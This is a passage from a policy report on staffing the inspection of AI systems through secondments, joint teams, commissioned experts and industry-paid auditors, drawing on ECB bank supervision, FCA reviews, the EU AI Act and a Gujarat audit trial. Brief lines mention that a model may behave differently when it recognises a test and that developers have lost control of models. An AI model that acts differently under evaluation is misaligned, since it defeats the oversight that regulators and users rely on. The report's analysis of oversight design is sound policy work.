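CAISSI has the greatest trouble with continuity. It has lost staff as well as directors, and a regulator that arranged in March to receive its findings could have found a different person in charge by May. The AI Office has a milder version of the problem because its new posts are contract positions, and some people may leave when their contracts end. Regulators can keep copies of the test results and methods they receive, so that a change of staff at the institute doesn't leave them without these records.

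Regulators can also make some use of other countries' institutes. Christoph reports that the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is developing shared evaluation methods. A regulator in a small country with no institute could use a British result if it trusted the method. Before relying on the result, it would still need at least one engineer of its own to check that the bank or hospital was running the model version the institute had tested.

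## Borrowing specialists through secondments and joint teams

A regulator with no engineer to check a testing institute's results could borrow one, on secondment or through a joint team that several authorities staff. Borrowing can be quicker than hiring, and the regulator doesn't have to find the specialist other work between inspections. But the home employer still decides the specialist's pay and promotion and can usually call them back. The euro area has supervised its largest banks with borrowed staff since 2014, and its auditors have documented the problems this causes.

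### Who lends, and on what terms

Loans between public bodies raise the fewest conflicts of interest. Suppose an AI testing institute lends the banking supervisor an adversarial tester for three months to work on the lending assistant. The institute keeps paying the salary, perhaps with a refund from the supervisor, and the supervisor directs the daily work. The tester already works under public-sector secrecy rules and has no commercial stake in the result. But the institute is also short of adversarial testers, so it may lend the one it can most easily spare. An exchange helps because neither side loses a post. The European Central Bank (ECB) describes such exchanges with the EU's insurance and securities authorities in its annual report for 2025.

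A university researcher might join the regulator for an academic year, with the regulator reimbursing the salary so that the university can pay someone else to teach. Researchers may know the newest testing methods but very little about lending law. They will also want to publish, so the regulator has to agree with them in advance on what they can write about a bank's confidential records. The regulator also needs to check their funding. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel warns that academic partners may have industry money or relationships that compromise their independence.

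The people who know the latest models best work at companies. According to von Knebel, Britain brings financial-services professionals into government on secondment, Singapore moves people both into and out of government, and Canada aims to bring 50 outside leaders into its public service through the Build Canada Exchange. A company may keep paying some or all of a seconded employee's salary, which saves the regulator money but worsens the conflict of interest.

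Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when regulators borrow engineers to inspect advanced AI. An engineer on loan from one of the few companies building the most advanced models can't credibly inspect their own employer, and the other companies will object to showing their weights to a competitor's employee. The engineer could still build test software, train the regulator's staff or explain how developers usually run their evaluations, but the regulator would have to find its inspectors elsewhere.

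Longer loans give a regulator more inspection time for each month of salary. Suppose a borrowed tester needs two months for security vetting and learning the regulator's systems, and a month at the end to write everything up. A six-month loan leaves three months for inspections, enough for one in the ten-regulator example. A two-year loan costs four times as much in salary but leaves 21 months, enough for seven inspections.

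Von Knebel points out that borrowed expertise can make a regulator more dependent if the regulator doesn't keep what it learns. A regulator can reduce this risk by pairing each borrowed specialist with a permanent employee who watches the tests being built and can rerun them later. The agreement should also require the specialist to leave behind the test code, the raw results and a record of what didn't work.

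### How the euro area staffs its bank supervision

In November 2014 the ECB took over direct supervision of about 130 of the euro area's largest banks, which held more than four-fifths of the area's banking assets. National authorities kept the smaller banks. For each large bank the ECB set up a joint supervisory team of its own staff and people from the national authorities. A coordinator from the ECB leads the team and shouldn't normally come from the bank's home country. Sub-coordinators at the national authorities organise the work there. If a bank has a large subsidiary in another euro-area country, its team also includes supervisors from that country.

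The European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016) examined the system after about a year of operation and found that the European Central Bank (ECB) had set it up on schedule. The auditors could only partly judge how efficiently it ran because the ECB refused to hand over some of the documents they asked for.

The teams ranged from an average of 44 full-time equivalents for the largest banks to about five for the smallest group. The ECB had wanted to supply a quarter of the staff and have national authorities supply the rest, but never explained the ratio. Having budgeted for 403 posts, it needed 1,209 people from national authorities. The authorities offered 1,005, then cut this to 834, partly because the first figure had wrongly included on-site inspectors. In January 2015 they were supplying 801.

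By March 2016 the ECB had raised its own contribution to 455 people. Even with the 830 or so people the national authorities had most recently offered, the teams were still about a fifth smaller than the ratio implied. The ECB told the national authorities that it had only about 60% as much capacity per bank for ongoing supervision as its American counterparts.

The ECB couldn't do much about this, because no binding rule said how many people each authority had to send. In September 2015 it asked 12 authorities for more staff. Six agreed in full and the others in part, one of them only after months of delay. Some national representatives on the ECB's Supervisory Board objected that they had never made commitments and had only answered staffing surveys.

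The ECB also had little influence over who came. It could reject a nominee, but the 12 authorities that answered the auditors' questionnaire said it had never done so. It had no procedure for checking nominees' qualifications, and it said data protection rules limited what it could ask about them.

National staff answered to the team's coordinator for their work on the team and to their own authority for everything else, including promotion and discipline. At first the ECB had no formal way to report on their performance. Even after it began a pilot, only a third of the authorities that replied said they considered its feedback in their own appraisals. The auditors worried that staff would put their home authority's work first, which seems reasonable because that authority decided their promotions. In some teams, national members consulted specialists at home while ECB members asked specialists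 in Frankfurt the same question, which duplicated work and delayed decisions.

### Borrowed inspectors inside the banks

On-site inspections, in which a separate team investigates one subject at the bank in depth, relied on borrowed people even more. The ECB led 12% of the 235 inspections that took place between January and October 2015 and supplied only 8% of the inspectors. Supervisors had asked for 576 inspections that year, and the ECB approved 250. It rejected some requests as unjustified and dropped others because nobody was available to do them.

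The headcount also overstated the help, since the 1,155 inspectors and inspection leaders listed by national authorities were equivalent to only 555 full-time staff. The auditors also heard that some of the authorities' figures were unreliable. In early 2015, 56% of the people leading inspections or reviews of banks' risk models had less than three years' experience of doing so, and only three national authorities could supply all the skills the work required.

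During 2015, authorities became less willing to send inspectors abroad. The ECB paid for travel but not salaries, so an authority that lent an inspector for a long foreign mission paid for work that mainly helped someone else. Five of the seven authorities that answered a question on funding wanted the ECB to cover salaries too.

Most of these problems lasted. The European Court of Auditors' *Supravegherea în UE a riscului de credit al băncilor* (2023), the Romanian edition of a later report on credit risk, rated the ECB's assessments of that risk as good but found that the ECB used its powers inefficiently. Nine of 22 national supervisors were still sending too few people to the joint teams, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023).

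In its reply to the auditors, the ECB (2023) said its own employees made up around 7% of on-site staff, slightly less than in 2015. It acknowledged that in 2021 it couldn't find staff for 10% of one group of priority investigations and 26% of another. Although it had expected to borrow or buy in inspectors, it had also approved 43 new permanent posts for 2023 to take over on-site work from consultants, without raising the fees that banks pay.

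The system still gets a lot done. In 2025 the ECB and the national authorities launched 163 on-site inspections, 22 of them on IT risk, and 77 investigations of banks' internal models. These visits produced almost 63% of the new demands that supervisors made on banks that year. But a count of demands doesn't show whether inspectors found the most serious faults. The auditors complained in 2016 that the ECB had no formal way to measure its own effectiveness, and the ECB developed one only in 2025.

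### Did mixed teams make supervision stricter?

Researchers have tested whether the change affected supervisors' decisions as well as their workload. The best evidence for AI inspection comes from banks' internal risk models, because there too the company builds a model and the supervisor has to decide whether to trust it. A bank uses its model to give each loan a risk weight, and it must hold more capital against loans with higher weights, so it has a reason to report low ones.

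*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) uses German loan records from 2008 to 2017. The records cover 43 banks that calculated risk weights with their own models, of which 29 moved to ECB supervision and 14 stayed with the German authorities. Many companies borrowed from banks in both groups, so the researchers could compare the weights that different banks gave the same company at the same time. This rules out riskier customers as the explanation for any difference between the groups.

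After the move, risk weights at the ECB's banks rose by about 7 percentage points compared with those at the other banks. Losses on the loans didn't change, so the loans had apparently not become riskier. Before the move, the larger banks reported weights about 8 points lower than smaller banks did for the same company, even though the larger banks lost more on those loans. The ECB had more or less removed an advantage that the previous supervisor had allowed.

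The mix of people on the team seems to have mattered. The ECB was so short of staff that the teams for its smallest banks consisted mostly of national supervisors under an ECB coordinator. When the researchers excluded those banks, the effect rose to 8.4 points. They then compared mid-sized banks with and without subsidiaries elsewhere in the euro area, which affected the share of home-country supervisors on their teams. Banks with a slightly lower share had risk weights about 2 points higher. This is consistent with the first result, but the comparison involves few banks.

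Haselmann and colleagues think self-interest explains the earlier leniency. Large banks, which can offer supervisors better jobs and spend more on lobbying, got easier treatment. Struggling banks did not, even though their failure would have hurt the local economy. Alternatively, the German authorities may have had too few people to challenge the more complicated models at large banks. Both explanations would favour bringing in outsiders, but if the second is right, adding staff from the same authorities could have helped just as much.

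The ECB's supervisors asked for more cautious estimates across the board, but seem to have been worse than local supervisors at spotting which estimates were wrong. The researchers scored how well each group's models separated borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't, with 0 for a random guess and 1 for a perfect model. The score fell from 0.63 to 0.61 at the larger banks under the ECB and rose from 0.52 to 0.58 at the banks that stayed with local supervisors. In the lending example, an outside inspector might insist on a wider safety margin for every test but miss the one branch where the assistant misreads payslips.

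Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues report more favourable results in *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking*, using credit records from 15 European registers. Banks under central supervision lent less to high-risk firms and more to firms with no overdue loans, particularly in countries under financial stress. This looks more like better selection of borrowers than general caution.

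Haselmann and colleagues also found that some risky lending moved to the smaller banks, which still had local supervisors. Something similar could happen with AI if joint teams inspected only the largest companies and smaller ones took over the riskiest products.

### Joint teams for technology providers

The EU has since applied the idea to the companies that supply technology to its financial firms. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, three European authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, decide which suppliers are critical and oversee them together. PwC Legal (2026) reports that they named 19 suppliers in November 2025, put the banking authority in charge of each, and set up joint examination teams by the end of that year. The teams include staff from the European authorities and from the national supervisors of the banks, insurers and investment firms that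 use the supplier.

The 19 include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If the bank's lending assistant runs on one of those clouds, a joint team could examine how the cloud company protects the bank's data and recovers from a breakdown. The team would have less reason to examine whether a model in that cloud treats applicants differently because of their names.

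It's too early to judge the inspections. The first full cycle of oversight, including the first examinations, was due in 2026, according to GRC Report's *ESAs Set Out 2026 Agenda with Focus on DORA Oversight, Consumer Protection*. In their July 2025 guide, the European Supervisory Authorities (2025) allow for revisions as they gain experience.

The law does fix the funding weakness of the bank teams. Suppliers pay oversight fees from 2026, and the authorities can use that money to reimburse the costs of staff on the joint teams. A national supervisor that lends a cloud specialist shouldn't have to bear the salary, although it still loses the specialist. The law is weaker on enforcement. The overseer can fine a supplier that withholds information, but it can only recommend that the supplier fix a fault. If the supplier refuses, national supervisors would have to put pressure on the banks that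 use it.

### Fellowships and the revolving door

Fellowships let technical specialists work in government for a fixed term without making a career of it. The US government announced the Tech Force in December 2025 to bring technologists into federal agencies for about two years, with large technology companies as partners. Its main purpose is to modernise the government's own technology, but a regulator could use the same kind of appointment to hire inspectors. Two years is long enough for several inspections. The partnerships could create a conflict of interest, though, because a fellow may be looking for a job at a partner company while still working for its regulator.

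The usual safeguard against conflicts of interest is a waiting period before officials can join a regulated company. This doesn't work for secondees from industry, who are expected to return to their employers, and it discourages people from applying for fellowships. Regulators therefore need to know how much the prospect of a job in industry harms officials' decisions, and studies disagree about this.

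The clearest evidence of harm comes from patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them. Patents granted in this way tended to be of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

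Studies of financial regulators point the other way. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined law firms defending accounting cases had generally been tougher in such cases, for example in the damages they won. It also found signs of leniency in some groups. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more American bank supervisors left for private jobs when enforcement was more intense. That fits better with banks paying for people who understand strict rules than with banks rewarding leniency.

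Von Knebel's review also cites studies in which companies preferred to hire tougher regulators. But it mentions evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry's interests in their final year in office.

These findings may differ because of who can see the official's work. A patent examiner mostly decides alone, and the firm that gains is the one most likely to notice. A lawyer who wins a large case demonstrates their skill to every potential employer. An AI inspector who quietly passes a model is in a position like the examiner's, while one who publishes a well-argued finding of a fault is closer to the lawyer's. If that is right, regulators could reduce the risk by having two people sign each result, publishing the main findings with the inspectors' names, and keeping inspectors off cases involving likely employers in their last months in the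 job. None of the studies covers AI inspectors, so applying them here is a guess.

### What borrowed inspectors do well and badly

Borrowing can give a regulator access to specialists it could never justify hiring, such as someone who knows how models leak private data and is needed for only a month. The quality of the help depends on whom the lender chooses. The ECB's experience suggests that a borrower should agree a list of required skills with the lender, interview the nominees, and be willing to turn some away.

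The best argument for mixed teams is that they are more independent. A supervisor who has worked with a bank for years will find it easier to challenge its model if half the team has never met the bank's managers. For advanced AI, teams would include people from other regulators, other countries' institutes or universities, and developers' employees would be kept off the inspection itself. The team should also include someone who knows the company well, since the German evidence suggests that outsiders miss things.

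A specialist could arrive within days if the terms, security clearances and names are already on file. Otherwise, the legal work may take longer than the inspection. Loans of staff are also least reliable in an emergency, because a flaw in a widely used model would make every lender want its own people back.

That makes borrowing a poor basis for routine work. Each inspection takes one person-year. If the ten regulators staffed their 20 inspections a year entirely with people lent by one another and by outside bodies, and a fifth of the promised staff never came, as in the euro-area teams, they would have to cancel or postpone four inspections. A binding agreement would help. It could state how many days each lender owes, require several months' notice before a recall, reimburse lenders for salaries as well as travel, and make the team leader's appraisal of borrowed staff count towards their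 promotion at home.

Continuity is the weakest point of secondments, because the specialists with the most useful knowledge of past inspections leave on a fixed date. A regulator needs at least one permanent engineer to keep the tests and recognize faults that recur.

Borrowed inspectors, like a shared unit's engineers, have access and legal authority only if the regulator formally appoints them under its own powers. A joint team needs such an appointment from every authority whose powers it uses, and its members must know which findings they may pass to their own authorities. The ECB and the national authorities share a common body of banking law, but a joint inspection of the lending assistant by a banking supervisor, a consumer regulator and a data protection authority would have to work under three separate laws.

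## Commissioning outside experts who answer to the regulator

A regulator that can't hire or borrow a specialist can commission an outside firm or university to do the work. Unlike an auditor hired by the company, a commissioned expert answers a question the regulator has written. The regulator also appoints the expert or approves the company's choice, and receives the findings directly, even if the company pays.

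In the lending example, an auditor working for the bank might truthfully report that the bank followed its own validation policy. The supervisor could instead commission an expert to run the name test on five hundred applications it chose, and the bank couldn't narrow the question to one it was sure to pass.

### Skilled-person reviews

British financial regulators have this power under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. When the Financial Conduct Authority is worried about a firm or needs more analysis, it can order a review by an outside expert, whom the law calls a skilled person. The authority always sets the scope and the firm always pays, but either can appoint the expert.

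The FCA reports that it ordered 31 reviews in the 2025/26 financial year. The firm under review appointed the expert in 26 of them, and the FCA did so in five. Twelve reviews concerned financial crime and eight risk controls. Only one came under technology and information management, so the scheme's recent record provides little evidence of whether these experts could test an advanced AI model.

Nineteen reviews finished during the year at a total cost of £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. At £125,000 a year for a specialist, one average review costs as much as the 20 person-years that ten regulators need for all their AI inspections in the earlier example. The comparison is a little unfair, because some reviews are probably much bigger jobs than an AI inspection, and an outside firm's price includes overheads and profit. Costs also varied widely. Three of the 19 reviews were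 in insurance and cost about £625,000 together, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026), so the other 16 averaged about £2.9 million.

Because the firm pays, the regulator has little financial reason to keep its question narrow. Insurance Times quotes a complaint that some reviews are so broad that they "feel like a fishing expedition" and take a lot of preparation. It reports that in an earlier year four insurance reviews with an FCA-appointed expert cost £1.9 million, while four with an expert chosen by the firm cost about £780,000. The figures don't show that direct appointment is poor value, because some of the gap may be tax, which the FCA includes only in the cost of its own appointments, and the FCA may appoint the expert itself in the hardest cases.

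Eleven firms carried out all of the FCA's 31 expert reviews in 2025/26. That is enough for some competition, but fewer firms will be able to test advanced AI, and some of them will already work for the developers. The bigger concern is that the company under review usually picks the expert. An expert who wants more of this work has to satisfy the FCA, which sees the report, without becoming known as harsh among the companies that might hire them. For a disputed AI system, the regulator would do better to appoint the expert itself.

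### The ECB's review of bank models

The closest precedent for inspecting complex models at scale is the European Central Bank's review of euro-area banks' internal risk models, which help determine how much capital banks must hold. After the financial crisis, supervisors suspected that these models were giving different results for reasons unrelated to risk. The ECB began investigating in early 2016, and its inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. It published the final report, *Targeted Review of Internal Models*, in 2021.

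The ECB could not inspect every credit model because there were too many, so it chose those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst. The models it inspected covered 66% of the relevant lending.

An average team had between eight and nine people, about three of them from outside, mainly consultants. An employee of the ECB or a national authority always led the team. Outside staff did most of the work on IT and data quality. An investigation took about 30 weeks on average, 14 of them on site. If everyone worked full time during those 14 weeks, that part took about 120 person-weeks, two and a half times the 48 in the ten-regulator example. Inspecting a complicated AI system could easily take that much work.

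The ECB spent €45.7 million on consultants for this project in 2018 alone, 60% of what it spent on consultants for all its supervision. It recovers such costs through an annual fee on the banks it supervises, so the industry paid for the consultants without any bank paying its own inspectors.

The teams reported more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them serious. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, but 74% of its 253 decisions limited how they could do so. A typical limit required the bank to raise its estimated default rates by 10 to 20% until it had fixed the model.

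These limits, together with model changes that the ECB approved along the way, added about €275 billion (12%) to the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total used to set their capital requirements. At the basic minimum of 8%, the banks would need about €22 billion more capital.

The ECB concluded that its project had fully achieved its aims, but this was an assessment of its own work. The number of findings overstates the banks' mistakes, since some findings arose because rules had been unclear or national supervisors had interpreted them differently. Not all of the capital increase was a penalty for faults, because 81 of the investigations also reviewed changes the banks wanted to make.

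### How the ECB kept its inspectors consistent

The 200 investigations drew staff from many countries and consultancies, so two teams could easily have treated the same fault differently. The ECB began guarding against this before the first visit. Specialists from the ECB and national authorities wrote a public guide to how the ECB interpreted the rules, and revised it after more than 1,100 comments. They also prepared standard data requests and a set of inspection techniques that every team had to use.

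During each investigation, the team had regular calls with these specialists. Once the team had drafted its report, a specialist from the ECB or another national authority checked that similar faults had led to similar findings with similar severity ratings. The bank saw the report and commented on its accuracy only after this check. Other specialists later compared finished reports across banks and in several cases added findings to them. The ECB also approved its decisions in batches so it could compare them.

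Commissioned AI inspections would need something similar. Suppose two consultancies inspect lending assistants at two banks, and both find that changing the applicant's name alters an extra 5% of recommendations. One might call this minor and the other severe. The regulator could prevent that by setting the severity scale itself and having one person read both drafts. The order of the ECB's checks is also worth copying, because it let the bank correct errors without influencing the first version.

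Consistency took time, though. The checks and the final report accounted for about 16 of the average 30 weeks.

### How far bank models resemble AI models

In both cases the company has a reason to make its model look safer than it is, and inspectors have to check the data as well as the documents. Every credit investigation in the ECB's review included a data quality check, and the ECB concluded that on-site work was the best way to find weaknesses, although it cost more than reading documents at a desk.

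The main difference is that a bank's model makes a prediction that inspectors can check against later events. If it predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default and 4% do, the model was probably wrong. A general-purpose AI model does thousands of different things, often with no single correct answer, and it may behave differently if it recognises a test. The ECB's inspectors could also compare banks' models with detailed requirements in European law. Banks need approval for major changes to these models, whereas an AI developer may update its model while the inspectors are still testing it.

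Bank models for loans that rarely default are a better parallel to the worst dangers of AI. With few past defaults, banks struggled to show that their estimates were right, and 96% of these investigations produced at least one serious finding about the main estimates. The ECB responded by placing more limits on the models. International standard-setters went further, deciding that banks should no longer use their own models to estimate losses on some of these loans. Regulators may likewise have to stop relying on AI companies' own risk estimates when a failure would be catastrophic but has never happened, because more testing can't make up for the lack of past cases.

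Limits are also useful when repairs are slow. More than 40% of the ECB's orders gave banks between 12 and 18 months to comply, and an AI developer might replace a model twice in that time. A supervisor could let the bank keep using its lending assistant in the meantime, on condition that a loan officer reconsiders every refusal without seeing the assistant's advice.

### Appointed experts under the EU's AI Act

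The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office must first consult a board of member-state representatives. It can then evaluate a model only to resolve doubts about compliance left by the developer's documents, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most advanced models.

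The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules allow much deeper access than most outside evaluators get. The Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and can ask for everything the developer's own employees can reach. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't learn what the evaluators are looking for by watching the tests.

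The Commission can choose experts through an open call, and it can keep a standing list and pick from it without another competition. It can also directly appoint members of its scientific panel, which has 60 independent specialists, most of them academics. The panel took office in June 2026 for two years (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

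The panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model if a majority of its members, at least 31 of the 60, agree. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025), if a national authority asks for the panel's help and the Office agrees that the request is necessary and proportionate, the Commission assigns three members to the request. Three good specialists could help a banking supervisor a great deal, but only with enforcing the AI Act. The panel also has to serve every member state, and its members have other jobs.

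The AI Office also buys technical work in advance. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for outside help with assessing risks. A group led by FAR.AI, a research organisation, won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It will describe how attacks might happen and supply standard tests and assessments of advanced models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won work on risks to society after helping the Office prepare its code of practice for developers.

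Repeat suppliers know the work, which helps them win more of it. The EU's auditors found this risk in the Commission's wider use of consultants, according to The Brussels Times' *EU auditors*. They also said that the Commission's checks for conflicts of interest followed the formal rules but relied largely on the consultants' own declarations.

Testing support structures are at an earlier stage. The European Commission's *Article 84* obliges the Commission to name at least one, to help national authorities with testing and give them independent technical advice. These structures would suit a sector regulator better than the panel, because they are meant to be permanent. Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* describes a Commission call, since closed, for a pilot that was to produce tested procedures, training material and recommendations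 for a permanent facility. In an action plan of July 2026, the Commission also promised a call to set up EU-level evaluation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted action plan on cybersecurity and artificial Intelligence*. A regulator that needs help in 2027 shouldn't count on either being available.

### Writing the question and checking the answer

A regulator with no technical staff can hire an expert but will struggle to get a useful report. If it asks whether a lending assistant is fair, the expert can choose an easy definition of fairness and reach a reassuring answer. A better instruction specifies the claim to test, the model version, how many applications to use, how many times to repeat each test, and what comparison result would count as a failure.

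Someone at the regulator then has to challenge the expert's report. An engineer could rerun fifty of the five hundred applications and ask which tests the expert tried and dropped. If writing the expert's instructions takes two weeks and checking the report takes three, two inspections a year would take about a fifth of one engineer's time, which even a small regulator could spare.

The ECB came to prefer its own staff even for occasional work. It had hired consultants for about six months every two years to help with stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a severe recession. Andrea Enria (2019), then head of its supervisory board, told members of the European Parliament that the ECB would recruit staff instead. He said the ECB had to acquire the consultants' knowledge again for each test, and that permanent staff could inspect banks' models between tests. He expected the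 change to save money overall, and admitted that it was harder to make sure outside firms kept to their contracts. His argument applies to AI inspection. A regulator should employ people whose skills it can use between inspections, and commission outside experts for skills it needs only during them, such as expertise in biological weapons.

### Judging commissioned experts by the six tests

Commissioning outside experts gives a regulator the widest choice of skills, because it can hire a rare specialist for a month. The expert's access depends on the regulator's powers. An expert working for the AI Office could see a developer's model weights, while one reviewing the bank would probably start with whatever access the bank has. The expert has no legal authority to order fixes, so the regulator must be willing to act on the report.

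An outside expert's independence depends mostly on the contract. When BlackRock, an investment company, helped with the ECB's stress tests, it had to separate that team from colleagues who advised large financial institutions, according to another letter from Enria (2019). It couldn't sell stress-test services to the banks during the tests or for a period afterwards, and it could use the ECB's data only on the ECB's computers. Under its rules for AI experts, the Commission considers an expert's contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer under evaluation can object to an expert. The rules set no waiting period after an evaluation, so an expert could evaluate a model and then immediately work for its developer. The Commission could add a waiting period to its contracts.

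The Commission also has to consider whether it has appointed the same expert before. This helps prevent the expert and the Commission from becoming too close, but it may exclude the people with the most experience, and there are so few qualified evaluators that the Commission can't be too strict.

This approach is weaker on speed and continuity. Finding an expert, checking for conflicts and agreeing terms could take months, and the ECB had to postpone or extend some of its investigations because it couldn't staff them. As with secondments, agreeing terms in advance would avoid much of this delay, if the experts also commit to being available at short notice. The regulator should also keep the test code and results. Otherwise it may have to pay another firm to build the same test the next time the bank changes its model.

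## Relying on auditors paid for by the industry

A regulator that can't afford to employ inspectors or commission an expert may have to rely on an auditor the company hires. This costs the government very little, and the auditor can start as soon as the company signs a contract. But an auditor who reports a serious fault risks losing the company as a customer.

### What honesty costs an auditor

Suppose an audit firm has ten AI companies as clients and expects each to pay it $4 million in fees over the next few years. It finds a serious fault at one of them. If it reports the fault, that client leaves, and the firm earns $36 million from the other nine. If it stays silent, it keeps all ten and earns $40 million, unless somebody discovers the false report and the regulator bans the firm. If p is the chance of discovery, staying silent earns the firm $40 million × (1 − p) on average, so it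 earns more by reporting the fault only if p is above 10%.

If an auditor has n equally valuable clients, the chance of discovery needed to deter a false report is 1/n. This is a problem in advanced AI because so few companies work on the most advanced models. A firm that audited two of them would need to face a 50% chance of discovery, and few regulators catch half of all false reports.

The calculation leaves out conscience, lawsuits and clients who want to hear bad news, and it assumes that an unfavorable report always loses the auditor the client. Still, it suggests that a regulator could encourage honest reporting by checking more reports or by stopping companies from dismissing auditors who report faults.

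### Auditors and factories in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested both changes together in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants have had to hire and pay a private firm for a yearly environmental audit, which they send to the state's pollution regulator.

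As safeguards, the rules already required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years running, and let them lose their certificate for false reports. But the regulator didn't believe the audits, so it gave most of them only a cursory review. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, though one at a typical textile factory should have cost roughly $800, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

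The trial covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system for two years. Plants in this group were randomly assigned an auditor instead of choosing their own. A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee of $900. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund also paid for accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors getting $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter getting $700.

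Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The auditors didn't know this would happen, so the results show how they behaved when they expected nobody to check.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
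| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Where plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported only 7% of soot and dust readings as over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors seem to have preferred readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), which look more believable than very low ones. The reform removed about four-fifths of the false passes.

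Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more pollution at plants where it had been assigned than at plants it audited under the other system. So the reform changed how firms behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits than in the comparison group. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also increased the estimated effect. Capping the most extreme readings reduced it to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, although the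 researchers had evidence that those readings were real.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial doesn't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every reformed plant got the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Reported pollution at the reformed plants did rise by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. There was no similar rise at the other plants, which suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at their own clients' plants after a surprise check there.

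The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. If a plant can still choose its auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when somebody checks a few reports. If the auditor is assigned but nobody checks the reports, the plant can offer a bribe. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, an assigned auditor may skip it.

A regulator that copied only the random assignment would therefore take a risk. It would also need to act on the reports. Plant owners in Gujarat had reason to fear an honest audit, because in the year before the trial the regulator had cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth at least once.

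Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and auditing AI differs from auditing pollution in several ways. Chimney emissions have a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, while an AI auditor has to decide what to measure. The colleges could repeat a reading ten days later, but by then a developer may have updated its model. A second auditor could check the first only if the developer kept a copy of the tested version and the first auditor handed over the test materials. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, which made random assignment easy.

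The trial is still the best available evidence, because the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements. In the lending example, the banking supervisor could do something similar by rerunning a random fifth of the auditor's test applications on the same version of the assistant. The supervisor would have to allow for random variation, but if the auditor reported that the name change altered 1% of recommendations and it altered 8% in the rerun, the supervisor would have reason to question the audit.

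### Accounts, aircraft and breast implants

Companies also pay their own financial auditors. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from its investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from consulting for Enron in 2000 than from auditing it, so a dispute over the accounts would have put both incomes at risk.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which put the auditors of listed companies under a private non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit these companies, inspects audit firms and can fine them. The act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly,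 but Congress declined.

In each year from 2022 to 2024, the board's inspectors concluded in more than a third of the audits they examined that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. These figures don't measure how many company accounts are wrong, because the inspectors concentrate on risky audits and an auditor with thin evidence may still reach the right answer. But weak audits remain common two decades after the reform, and outsiders know this only because the board inspects the auditors.

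The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees carry out some of its certification work on Boeing aircraft. Boeing gave its 737 MAX new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Reviews found that FAA officials had not fully understood what the software could do, and congressional investigators criticised the conflict of interest in having employees check their own company's work. A law passed in 2020 required the FAA to approve these employees individually and forbade Boeing to interfere with them.

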